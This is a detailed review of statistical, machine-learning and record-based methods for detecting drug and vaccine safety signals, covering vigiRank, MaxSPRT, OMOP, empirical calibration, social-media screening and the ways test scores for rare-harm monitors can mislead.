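Sakaeda, Kadoyama and colleagues (2014), in *Commonality of Drug-associated Adverse Events Detected by 4 Commonly Used Data Mining Algorithms*, compared the four algorithms on FDA data and found the EBGM the most conservative. They thought this made it better suited to research on medicines in populations. But being conservative isn't enough to make a method better suited, because it could flag fewer drug-event pairs by raising fewer false alarms or by missing more harms.

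In 2015, a European project involving regulators, drug companies and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre published a broader comparison. The team ran 15 screening rules, built from five disproportionality measures, on 220 products in seven databases. No rule was best everywhere. The threshold strongly affected recall and precision, but by tuning it, a team could reach about the same performance with any of the measures. This makes sense because every measure starts from the same few counts, so a strict threshold on one can flag much the same drug-event pairs as a looser threshold on another. The same rule performed differently from one database to another, and precision fell as products aged.

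If people often take two medicines together and one causes a rash, the other will collect rash reports too. *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection* compared simple screening with two methods that correct for this in the French national database. Of the first 147 alerts from each method, 111 were the same for all three, and these had higher ratios, more reports or both. Simple screening added pairs with many reports but low ratios, while one of the adjusted methods added pairs with fewer than ten reports. Adjusting for other medicines mostly changes the order of the doubtful cases, but it may still be worth doing, since an earlier test on FDA's database found that methods that deal with masking and this kind of confounding performed better.

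There is stronger evidence that screening is better than no screening. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010) reports that when the European Medicines Agency evaluated its own system, screening found the problem significantly earlier than routine work in about 54 per cent of cases involving a clinically important reaction. FDA's white paper reports that screening with the EBGM alone, using a threshold that staff had set beforehand, picked up seizures with fever in young children after the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine. The screening also showed strong scores for severe liver injury in children on propylthiouracil but not on methimazole, although doctors had used the two thyroid medicines interchangeably for over 60 years.

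FDA also cites a faulty heart defibrillator lead that screening could have flagged in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did. This example is weaker evidence because the analysts already knew which product to look at.

### Ranking pairs by more than counts

Disproportionality analysis counts a detailed hospital report as much as a one-line form, though a human assessor would weigh them differently. In 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre stopped relying on the information component (IC) alone to screen VigiBase and adopted vigiRank, a model that combines five kinds of evidence.

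One of the five is disproportional reporting, either in the whole database or within a group such as one age band. The others are the number of well-documented reports, the number of recent reports, the number with a written narrative, and the number of countries where the pair appears more often than expected. To count as well documented, a report must score at least 0.9 out of 1 for completeness, and each missing field, such as the dose or the time to onset, lowers that score. Each extra report of the same kind adds less than the one before, so medicines with very large numbers of reports do not automatically fill the top of the list.

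The model gives each predictor a weight and adds the weighted values to a starting value of −3.45. It then converts the total, s, to a score between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). In *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) work through a fictional pair with eight reports. Three are well documented, three are recent and three have narratives. The pair is reported disproportionately, with more reports than expected in four countries. Its total is −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19. The highest possible score is 0.34, and a pair with only disproportional reporting gets 0.023. The scores are useful for ranking pairs but are not real-world probabilities of harm, because they depend on the mix of examples that the developers chose for training.

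That mix consisted of 264 pairs that the European Medicines Agency had investigated as signals between 2003 and 2007, plus 5,280 random pairs with no related reaction in the European product information. The developers reconstructed VigiBase as it stood at the end of 2004. By then the agency had taken regulatory action on only 11 per cent of the 264 and was not yet aware of 45 per cent. This is a good design because reports surge after a public warning, which would make almost any method appear to perform well.

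They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real signal scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. vigiRank reached 0.775, the IC 0.736 and a plain count of reports 0.707. vigiRank's improvement over the IC was statistically significant but small, about the size of the IC's improvement over counting. All the test signals were European and from the early 2000s.

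vigiRank ranked the antipsychotic olanzapine high for slow heartbeat, although the pair had not produced an alert in the database as a whole. It had produced one among patients aged 12 to 17 and 18 to 44. vigiRank put the HIV medicine nelfinavir near the bottom for erythema multiforme, a skin reaction. In five of those reports the reaction had cleared up after the patient stopped the medicine, which an assessor might well have found persuasive.

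vigiRank ignores that kind of evidence because the fitting procedure dropped it. The developers had offered the model data on what happened when patients stopped or restarted the medicine, as well as the reporters' own opinions about the cause. None of it improved the predictions enough to stay in, perhaps because those fields are unreliable in the database. The predictors that survived measure how much information the reports contain, not whether it incriminates the medicine. A report earns credit for giving the time to onset even if the timing makes the medicine an unlikely culprit. This may work because clinicians write more when they are seriously worried.

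Caster and colleagues then examined how vigiRank had done in live use. In May 2014 the centre's staff had worked down a ranked list of pairs involving new medicines and serious events, each with at most 30 reports from at least two countries. They compared the outcome with that of a similar search between 2009 and 2013, when staff looked at pairs whose IC had crossed the threshold for the first time:

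| | vigiRank, 2014 | IC, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent for in-depth assessment | 18 | 215 |
| Judged to be signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |

With vigiRank, staff made about 32 initial assessments for each signal they found, compared with 84 before. This is the best evidence that a richer model helps, because experts judged new pairs that weren't used to build the model. But the result rests on only six signals. If staff had found three, 1.5 per cent of assessments would have led to a signal, close to the earlier rate of about 1.2 per cent.

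In this comparison, the centre's staffing changed as well as its method, with more people from more varied backgrounds working in shorter bursts. Caster and colleagues argue that this mainly affected which pairs went on to in-depth assessment. They are probably right that these changes don't explain the result, since stricter first readers would send fewer pairs forward but would not find more signals per pair read.

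A more serious difference is that staff reviewed the vigiRank pairs from the top down, whereas in the earlier period any pair that newly crossed the IC threshold qualified. Taking only the highest IC scores might have improved the earlier yield too. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain, and they call for independent verification. The test also measured only yield, so it gives no estimate of how many real signals were among the lower-ranked pairs that staff did not review.

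The Dutch centre, Lareb, built its own version. Its staff read every report sent directly by a patient or clinician, but not those that arrive through companies, so it depends on screening most for company reports. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2017), in *A prediction model-based algorithm for computer-assisted database screening of adverse drug reactions*, trained a model on 25,026 drug-reaction pairs with at least three reports each. The model used the number of reports, the lower limit of the ROR, the shares of reports from health professionals and from companies, and the average score on the Naranjo causality scale.

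A high count of reports was the strongest predictor, and a large share from health professionals also raised a pair's score. Having more than 75 per cent of reports come from companies lowered it. Scholl and colleagues suggest that company reports often list things that are not reactions, such as death, hospitalisation or the disease under treatment. Unexpectedly, pairs with an average Naranjo score above 2 did slightly worse than those with the lowest averages, other things being equal.

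The model's AUC was 0.740, compared with 0.649 for one that used only the number of reports and the ROR. The team also ranked the pairs missing from the official product information. Among the top 800, the number of "possible signals" rose from 98 (12.3 per cent) to 155 (19.4 per cent).

These figures warrant more caution than Uppsala's. A "possible signal" here was a pair that Lareb had already analysed in depth, usually because someone had noticed it while reading reports, so the model was good at finding what staff had already found. It also learned from reactions that were in the product information at the time of the study, many of them well known. Doctors may report a known reaction more readily than a new one, so a model trained this way can learn what established reactions look like instead of emerging ones. Scholl and colleagues recognise this problem, but they judged that it might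 not be feasible to find out when each of thousands of reactions was discovered. They reasonably present the benefit as earlier attention to some pairs.

### Classifiers with many predictors

vigiRank and the Lareb model add up a few weighted predictors, so an assessor can see why a pair ranks where it does. Two other methods, random forests and gradient boosting, can use dozens of predictors and find combinations that nobody specified. Both build on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest grows many trees on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Gradient boosting grows them one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that remain. CIOMS includes a project that uses another kind of decision tree to dismiss false alerts, but most research has tried to find more signals.

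Machine learning can appear to perform much better than statistical screening. In *Machine Learning for Detection of Safety Signals From Spontaneous Reporting System Data*, Bae, Baek and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on Korean reports about two cancer medicines. For nivolumab, gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.55 for the ROR and 0.49 for the IC. For docetaxel, the figures were 0.93, 0.51 and 0.48.

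There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is nearly this large. The nivolumab data contained 70 reactions from the product information and only 15 events that counted as harmless. To balance the two groups, the team generated artificial examples of the smaller one before splitting the data into training and test sets. Such examples are blends of real ones, so the test set probably contained cases very similar to those the model had trained on. The comparison also put the older scores at a disadvantage, because the team measured nivolumab against other cancer medicines. Many of these cause the same reactions, and a shared reaction gives a ratio near 1 even when nivolumab does cause it.

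Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) set a more realistic task in *Detecting early safety signals of infliximab using machine learning algorithms*. They chose five harms that had been added to the product information for infliximab, a rheumatoid arthritis medicine, after its approval. Gradient boosting and a random forest both flagged four of the five in the first year that those harms appeared in the Korean database. The ROR and IC flagged none before the product information changed. For agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, the alert came from data up to 2011, six years before the change.

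That would be a remarkable lead in practice, but the models may have drawn on reports that an assessor in 2011 did not have, because the researchers trained them on the 2009–2018 database and then applied them to yearly slices of it. The test was also very small, with five events for one medicine. Both methods missed the remaining harm, temporary loss of vision, which had few reports, none of them marked as serious.

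On a larger set of known answers, Lee and colleagues also found that gradient boosting had a recall of 79 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the ROR. But its specificity was lower, at 79 per cent compared with 99 per cent. If each method screened 10,000 pairs, 100 of which were real harms, gradient boosting would find 79 of the harms and raise 2,079 false alarms, while the ROR would find 18 and raise 99. Part of the gain in recall therefore comes from flagging far more pairs, which lowering a threshold would also do.

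The AUC accounts for this, and gradient boosting still scored higher on it, 0.82 to 0.59. In American data, with fewer predictors available, its AUC was 0.75, but it still beat the older scores. So the classifiers do seem to extract extra information from the reports. It is harder to tell how much of that is new knowledge about harm. Among 148 infliximab events with no established answer, both classifiers flagged 27, compared with two for the ROR and three for the IC. One of the 27 was "death", which is an outcome, not a reaction. The study did not investigate whether infliximab caused the other events.

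*Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods Versus Traditional Disproportionality Analysis* (Duru, Ezeja and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 comparisons published up to December 2025, nine of which favoured machine learning. Recall ranged from 43 to 100 per cent for machine learning and from 18 to 75 per cent for traditional methods. AUC ranged from 0.52 to 1.0 for machine learning and from 0.46 to 0.69 for traditional methods. In two studies, Bayesian scores or methods that adjust for patients' other characteristics did as well as machine learning or better. The review concludes that machine learning generally performs better, particularly for early detection and rare events.

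Nine out of 12 is less persuasive than it seems, because the studies differ in their databases, medicines and definitions of a correct answer. Two of the best results the review highlights, the AUC of 0.97 and the four early detections out of five, match those of the nivolumab and infliximab studies, which came from the same Korean research group. Bae and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which a random forest scored 0.52 and the IC 0.69, though they criticise it for not separating training data from test data. The gap between machine learning and the older scores therefore depends heavily on how researchers design the test. Neither Korean study included a trial like Uppsala's, in which assessors review new alerts and record how many become signals.

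## Monitoring health records and online posts instead of waiting for reports

Statistical screening can only find a harm that someone has reported. Pharmacies, hospitals and insurers record prescriptions and diagnoses whether or not anyone suspects a side effect. American health agencies now search those records directly to estimate how often an event happens among people who took a medicine, which they cannot do from case reports. These estimates are subject to biases that do not shrink as the database grows. Researchers have also tried monitoring social media, hoping to reach patients who never report anything, but had poor results in the main test.

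### What the records add and lose

To interpret 20 reports of appendicitis, we need to know whether 10,000 people took the medicine or 10 million. Insurance claims can show how many did. Suppose they show that, in a year, there were 30 cases of appendicitis among 20,000 people on the medicine and 20 cases among 20,000 similar people on an alternative. The rates are 1.5 and 1 per 1,000, so the estimated relative risk is 1.5. A PRR can't provide this estimate because it doesn't account for how many people took each medicine.

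Claims are the bills that providers send to insurers. *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2014) explains that claims list the medicine dispensed, the date, the number of days the supply should last and the diagnosis codes that justify payment. They usually omit over-the-counter medicines and medicines given in hospital, and they can't show whether the patient took the pills. Electronic health records, which clinicians keep for treatment, may add test results, weight and smoking. But an American patient often has a separate record with each provider, and researchers can rarely link them.

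Both sources lack the suspicion that prompts a case report. A psychiatrist who reports appendicitis in a patient on clozapine thinks the two may be connected, whereas an insurance claim has only a diagnosis code and a date. The code may stand for a disease that the doctor tested for and ruled out. The date is usually the date of the visit, so an illness that began before the patient first took the drug can appear to have started afterward.

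The choice of comparison group can also skew the results. Doctors prescribe proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, for symptoms that can be early signs of a bleeding ulcer, so people who take these medicines will have more bleeding than other people even if the medicines are harmless. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

FDA's system for searching such records is Sentinel. A 2007 law required the agency to set up active monitoring with access to data on 100 million people by 2012. Insurers and health systems in the network keep their own records in a common format. FDA sends them all the same analysis program and they return summary results, so the detailed records mostly stay with them. The Vaccine Safety Datalink is older and smaller. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it with a group of large healthcare organisations. *Robust Alpha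 Spending for Unstable Data* credits the Datalink with pioneering "rapid cycle analysis", in which analysts test the data repeatedly during a vaccination campaign.

### Why weekly checks need a higher bar

Each extra look at the data makes a false alarm more likely. A conventional test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate if analysts use it once. If they repeat it at equal intervals as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8 per cent with two looks, 19 per cent with ten and 25 per cent with twenty. Testing ten separate datasets once each would carry a 40 per cent chance. The chance is lower with accumulating data because every look reuses the earlier data.

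The Datalink's answer is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which sets a single limit for the whole series of looks. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how to calculate the limit by simulation. Analysts first decide how many looks they will take and estimate how many cases to expect by each one if the vaccine is harmless. At each look they compare the observed count so far, O, with the expected count, E, using the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

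LLR = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

The LLR measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the expected rate, and analysts set it to 0 if O is no larger than E. To find the limit, a computer simulates perhaps a million campaigns with a harmless vaccine and records the highest LLR each one reaches at any look. The limit is the value that only 5 per cent of the simulated campaigns exceed. In the real campaign, the system raises an alert the first time the LLR exceeds this limit.

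Suppose analysts expect 10 cases by now and the LLR limit is 3.5. In a one-off test, 16 cases would be significant, but they give an LLR of only 1.5. The LLR doesn't cross the limit until there are 20 cases, when it reaches 3.9. The four extra cases are needed because the analysts check often, and waiting for them delays the alert if the vaccine really is harmful.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the limit assumes data from earlier looks stay the same, but in practice claims arrive late and insurers correct them. The limit also protects only against chance, so making it stricter would not correct for changes in how data are collected. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of how the Datalink built its weekly testing, describes a trial run on the old whole-cell vaccine against whooping cough. The team expected more seizures in children given this vaccine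 than in those given the newer acellular one, but found fewer. Recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because the participating sites had begun to capture more data.

### The stroke alert for Pfizer's bivalent vaccine

In September 2022 the United States began giving bivalent COVID-19 boosters, which target both the original virus and the Omicron variant. Nicola Klein, who directs Kaiser Permanente's vaccine research centre, reported that 49.5 million doses had been given by 11 January 2023. Two days later, CDC and FDA announced that the Datalink had produced an alert for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain, among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's version.

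The Datalink had found 130 strokes in the three weeks after about 550,000 doses, according to Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines*. That is 24 per 100,000 people, which means little by itself because strokes are common at that age. The alert came from CDC checking whether strokes were more likely in the first 21 days after vaccination than in days 22 to 42. The comparison used only vaccinated people because the health of unvaccinated people may differ.

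A ratio of this kind can rise because the first period has more strokes than normal or because the second has fewer. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports evidence for the second explanation, since people in days 22 to 42 appeared to have fewer strokes than people who had not received the booster. If the rate were normal in the first period and a third below normal in the second, the ratio would be 1.5. It is unclear why the later rate was low.

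Over the next eight weeks the alert weakened and crossed the threshold only occasionally. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* confirms that it eventually lost statistical significance. Moderna's bivalent vaccine never produced a similar alert in the Datalink. FDA and the European Medicines Agency found no increased risk from Pfizer's vaccine in their own databases, and a French analysis of national health data reached a similar conclusion, according to *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration in patients aged 65 years*.

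The effectiveness study also found that, among Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the bivalent booster was 47 per cent effective against COVID-19-related clotting events, compared with the original vaccine alone. This finding is relevant to deciding whether to have the booster, but it can't show whether the booster itself causes some strokes.

The alert was most likely false, though a very small increase in risk would be hard to exclude. The Datalink monitors many outcomes for several vaccines, so it will sometimes raise a false alarm even if every limit works perfectly. The agencies could have handled the announcement better. The *Washington Post* reported that the alert had first appeared in late November, about seven weeks before the announcement, and Pink Sheet criticised the official statement for leaving out both that date and the number of strokes.

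### How often record studies get the wrong answer

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a research programme that drug companies helped to fund, tried to measure how reliable these studies are. Its researchers assembled 399 pairs of a medicine and one of four outcomes: kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper gut. For 165 pairs, there was good reason to think the medicine causes the outcome. The other 234 were negative controls, with no evidence of a link. The team ran seven kinds of analysis on five databases, each covering between 1.2 million and 46.5 million people, and varied the settings to produce more than 1,000 versions of the analyses.

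The best version for each outcome and database separated the two groups fairly well. Madigan and colleagues report AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 in 19 of the 20 combinations, and 1.00 for kidney injury in the smallest database. All of these best versions were self-controlled, meaning they compared each patient's time on the medicine with the same patient's time off it. This cancels out lasting differences between people, such as sex. Disproportionality analysis did poorly on health records, often performing close to chance.

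An analyst studying a new medicine should expect lower figures than these, because the team chose the best versions after seeing their scores. Many other settings of the same methods did no better than chance. Still, for one of the self-controlled methods, one choice of settings came within 0.10 of the best AUC in nearly every combination.

The estimates of risk were less trustworthy than the rankings. A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, and for negative controls the true relative risk is 1. The intervals from five of the seven methods included 1 less than half the time on average. Those from the best method, the self-controlled case series, included it 76 per cent of the time. A confidence interval allows only for chance, which is small in a database of millions, so a biased study can produce a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

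Changing the database could also reverse a result. In a separate OMOP analysis of 53 medicine-outcome pairs, researchers ran the same study designs on different databases. With a cohort design, which follows users of a medicine and a comparison group, the medicine in 11 pairs looked harmful in one database and protective in another, and both results were statistically significant. The self-controlled case series produced 19 such reversals, although self-controlled methods had done best in the main experiment. The databases agreed on both direction and significance for only nine pairs with the cohort design and five with the case series.

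Even studies of the same data can disagree. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) cites two studies of whether bisphosphonates, a class of bone medicine, raise the risk of oesophageal cancer. Both studies used the same database over roughly the same years, but they reached conflicting conclusions.

### Calibrating against harmless medicines

If harmless medicines often look harmful, researchers can measure how harmful they look and judge a new medicine against that. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues call this empirical calibration. It depends on negative controls, which are comparisons where no effect is expected, having the same kinds of bias as the question being studied. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of researchers who studied flu vaccination and also counted hospital stays for injuries.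 A flu vaccine shouldn't prevent injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them than unvaccinated people, the two groups probably differed to begin with.

Schuemie and colleagues imitated three published analyses. One used a cohort design to study isoniazid, a tuberculosis medicine, and liver injury. The other two examined sertraline, an antidepressant, and bleeding in the upper gut. Of these, one was a case–control study, which compares earlier medicine use in people who did and did not have the event, and the other was a self-controlled case series. The team got results similar to the originals and then ran the same analyses on medicines that nobody believes cause these outcomes. About 5 per cent of those should have been significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05:

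| Analysis | Negative controls | Significant before calibration | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, liver injury | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Case–control, gut bleeding | 46 | 33 | 5 |
| Self-controlled case series, gut bleeding | 46 | 33 | 3 |

To calibrate, the team took the logarithm of each negative control's estimate and fitted a bell curve to the results, after allowing for chance. The curve has a mean, μ, which is the average bias, and a standard deviation, σ, which is how much the bias varies from one medicine to the next. For a new medicine with log estimate y and standard error s, the test statistic is:

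z = (y − μ) ÷ √(σ² + s²)

The ordinary test assumes that μ and σ are both 0. Adding patients reduces s but does not change σ, so a small bias no longer produces a significant finding just because the study is huge.

In the case–control analysis, μ was 0.90, so a typical harmless medicine appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio was 2.2, and calibration raised its p-value from below 0.001 to 0.71. For isoniazid, the average bias was close to zero and σ was 0.54. Its odds ratio of 4.0 remained statistically significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01.

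Sertraline's American product information warns of bleeding, so calibration may have removed a real harm along with the false ones. Schuemie and colleagues expect calibration to greatly increase the number of missed effects, which is a serious drawback in a safety monitor. With a calibrated p-value of 0.71, this study could not tell sertraline from a harmless medicine, but that is not evidence that sertraline is safe.

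The team also estimated how many published findings would remain statistically significant after accounting for bias. They used software to extract results from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies, and 82 per cent of the estimates were significant. When they assumed a modest bias, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38 per cent of all estimates remained significant, so they concluded that at least 54 per cent of the significant findings would lose significance. Under the largest bias they considered, only 14 per cent of all estimates remained significant. But nobody measured the bias in those studies, so "at least" is too strong. The negative controls are better evidence, even though they come from just two databases.

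The 2023 study by Schuemie and colleagues combined calibration with the sequential limit. It used records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign and a list of 93 outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, such as a bruised toe. The team checked the data monthly for nine months and counted how many of these outcomes raised a false alarm:

| Correction | Compared with the previous year's rates | Self-controlled |
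|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparison, bias caused more false alarms than repeated testing did. Using a self-controlled design helped most, since it needed no correction. Historical comparisons are still used, however. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly MaxSPRT tests against background rates.

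Calibration assumes that the bias for a new vaccine-event pair resembles the bias for the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues admit that this is "a leap of faith" but argue convincingly that assuming no bias is a bigger one. They had no known harms in the swine flu data, so they could not count how many real harms the corrections would have hidden.

### Why Twitter and Facebook did poorly

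WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tested whether screening social media could find signals. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, looked at 75 medicines. They gathered millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015, and software picked out the medicines and events. They then applied the IC, the PRR and simple counts, and did the same with VigiBase reports from the same period. One set of known answers contained 200 validated signals and the other contained 62 changes to FDA product information:

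| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 200 signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| AUC, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

With AUCs this close to 0.5, using the posts to rank pairs was about as accurate as guessing. Caster and colleagues advised against broad screening of social media if it would take away from other safety work.

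Part of the trouble was the software, which found adverse events mainly by matching strings of text. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, calls this method extremely basic even for its time and argues that it severely undermines the conclusion. WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* gives this criticism some support. The software's recall for adverse events doubled when the team added phrases that people had used in past VigiBase reports.

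Software that understood posts better would still miss harms that people never post about. The report's examples of promising areas are "skin discomfort", "drug tolerance" and "elevated mood", all of which patients can notice for themselves. Early liver damage, by contrast, may show up only in a blood test. A current language model would probably be better than WEB-RADR's software at detecting effects that patients notice, but do little to detect those that only a test reveals.

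The project had more success with a phone app for sending ordinary case reports. The app added few reports in Europe, but reporting rose markedly in Burkina Faso and Zambia after it launched there.

### Language models that search clinical notes

Clinical notes are long and repetitive, but they contain much of what claims leave out, including what the doctor suspected and what other causes they considered. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, used GPT-4o to search the notes for skin reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer medicines that make the immune system more active. The software retrieves relevant passages, one agent drafts a yes-or-no answer, and another checks it. A human reviewer then reads the answer and the supporting excerpts and makes the decision.

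Two pairs of trained reviewers, one with the software and one without, assessed records from 160 patients. None of the reviewers was a dermatologist, but a dermatologist supplied the reference answers. The pair with the software had a recall of 91 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent, compared with 79 and 87 per cent for the other pair. They also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.82 compared with 0.50. In a benchmark on 100 patients' notes, GPT-4o alone had a recall of 82 per cent and a specificity of 88 per cent, but the team had apparently refined the model's instructions on the same notes.

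The evidence is promising, but with only two reviewers on each side, some of the gap could come from differences between the reviewers. The paper reports that the software cut review time by about half, but in a survey, reviewers recalled spending 15 minutes per chart without it and 10 with it, a reduction of a third.

Earlier results vary widely. Lu and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 was 64 per cent accurate on notes about CAR-T therapy, a treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, and another in which a smaller model detected heart inflammation in hospital patients with 95 per cent recall and specificity.

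The skin study's figures imply that about a third of the patients had a reaction, so precision would be much lower for a rare reaction. The reviewers and the software also searched for a reaction specified in advance. This approach can count cases once someone suspects a reaction, but the study did not test whether a model could detect one that nobody had thought to search for.

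## How monitors for rare harms are tested, and why their scores can mislead

Most monitors in pharmacovigilance look for something rare, and testing them on data where it is common can make a poor monitor look excellent. Scores also mislead when researchers test a method on harms that doctors already know well, on reports that arrived after a public warning, or on cases that were easy to find.

### How precision depends on the base rate

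Suppose a monitor checks N medicine-event pairs. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and s the specificity. There are b × N real harms, and the monitor flags a share r of them. There are (1 − b) × N harmless pairs, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − s of them. Precision is the number of hits divided by the number of flags, so N cancels out:

Precision = (r × b) ÷ [r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)]

Take a monitor with 80 per cent recall and 95 per cent specificity. The table compares a test set of 1,000 pairs, half of them real harms, with a more realistic 100,000 pairs that include 100 real harms:

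| | Test set | Realistic use |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Hits | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 25 of 500 | 4,995 of 99,900 |
| Total flags | 425 | 5,075 |
| Precision | 94% | 1.6% |

Both columns describe the same monitor, but its F1 score falls from 86 to 3 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 94 per cent.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a pair is a real harm by r ÷ (1 − s), which is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, but starting odds of 1 to 999 become only 16 to 999, a probability of about 1.6%.

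The multiplier would have to be 999 for half the flags to be real at a base rate of 0.1 per cent. With recall still at 80 per cent, that requires a specificity of about 99.92 per cent, which is hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a test on 1,000 harmless pairs with no false alarms shows only that specificity is probably above 99.7 per cent. If specificity were 99.7 per cent, precision would be 21 per cent. Showing that specificity is probably above 99.92 per cent would take about 3,750 harmless pairs with no false alarms.

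Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse guide. In realistic use, the monitor in the table is correct on about 95 per cent of the pairs, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.9 per cent. Niklas Norén, head of research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, similarly points out in Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2* that software for detecting duplicate reports would have superb accuracy if it never called anything a duplicate.

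Low precision can still be acceptable. CIOMS advises organisations to balance precision and recall according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harm is 99 times as bad as checking a harmless pair, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real harm is above 1 per cent. A precision of 1.6 per cent would then be good enough, if someone has time to check all 5,075 flagged pairs.

### Testing on reactions that doctors already know

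Many studies take their known answers from product information, because it is easy to obtain and regulators have approved it. Norén, Caster and colleagues (2014), in *Zoo or Savannah?*, compare this to learning to spot zebras in a zoo. They tested the IC and a plain count of reports on VigiBase, first with established reactions and then with emerging signals. The second test used the same 264 European signals as the vigiRank study, and the same 2004 version of the database:

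| Known answers | Real harms in the test | AUC, report count | AUC, IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established reactions | 16,811 | 0.739 | 0.622 |
| Emerging signals | 264 | 0.707 | 0.736 |

The second result reverses the order of the methods. Anyone who saw only the first might conclude, as Norén and colleagues put it, that the field had wasted 15 years on disproportionality analysis. A likely reason for the reversal is that patients report many established reactions, such as nausea, for all sorts of medicines, so these pairs have high counts but are not disproportionate. The two tests also used data from different years and different kinds of reaction, so whether the reactions were new or established may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the tests show that the choice of known answers can change which method scores better. This adds to the doubts about Lareb's model, which learned from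 established reactions and relied heavily on report counts.

Studies of health records have a similar problem. The painkiller naproxen is known to cause bleeding in the upper gut, so doctors tend not to give it to people who have recently had a bleed. In British general practice records, Norén and colleagues found that bleeding was unusually rare in the months before a first naproxen prescription. A self-controlled study that uses those months for comparison will exaggerate the increase afterwards. A cohort study will understate it, because naproxen users were less prone to bleeding to begin with.

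Doctors can't take such precautions against a harm that nobody suspects. Testing on established harms therefore gives self-controlled methods an unfair advantage, which may account for part of their success in the OMOP experiment. This advantage does not explain why they raised few false alarms in the swine flu study, which used only outcomes that the vaccine should not cause.

Known risks also change what doctors look for. Records of liver problems, mostly abnormal blood tests, jumped on the day patients were first prescribed simvastatin, a cholesterol medicine. A medicine can't damage the liver on the day it is prescribed, so doctors probably ordered liver tests because they knew of the risk.

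### Using reports that arrived after the warning

On 17 August 2010 the Swedish regulator announced that it was investigating narcolepsy, a disorder of sudden daytime sleep, in people who had received the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. VigiBase then held three reports of narcolepsy after the vaccine, all from Sweden. By June 2014, according to Norén and colleagues, it held 752 reports from 12 countries. Almost any method would find the link in the 2014 data, but only a sensitive method would find it in the first three reports.

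The remedy is backdating, which means removing every report that arrived after people recognised the harm. This works for methods that only count reports, but not for classifiers trained on later data, such as those in the infliximab study. It is also not enough for a language model, which was probably trained on years of articles about Pandemrix and narcolepsy, because removing reports from the database does not remove what the model learned from those articles.

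Researchers can avoid hindsight entirely by running a method on new data and using the signals that emerge during the study as the known answers. Norén and colleagues describe an American test of this kind on six products. However, it can take years to establish which signals are real. The method being tested can also influence which pairs get investigated, and so which are counted as real harms.

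### Filling a test set with easy cases

At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, researchers would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen pairs to find 100 real harms. To save work, they often enrich the test set by adding positives they already know about or can find with a quick search. Enrichment raises the base rate, so precision measured on the test set will be too high. CIOMS warns that recall can be too high as well, because positives that are hard for the software to find are often hard for the researchers to find too.

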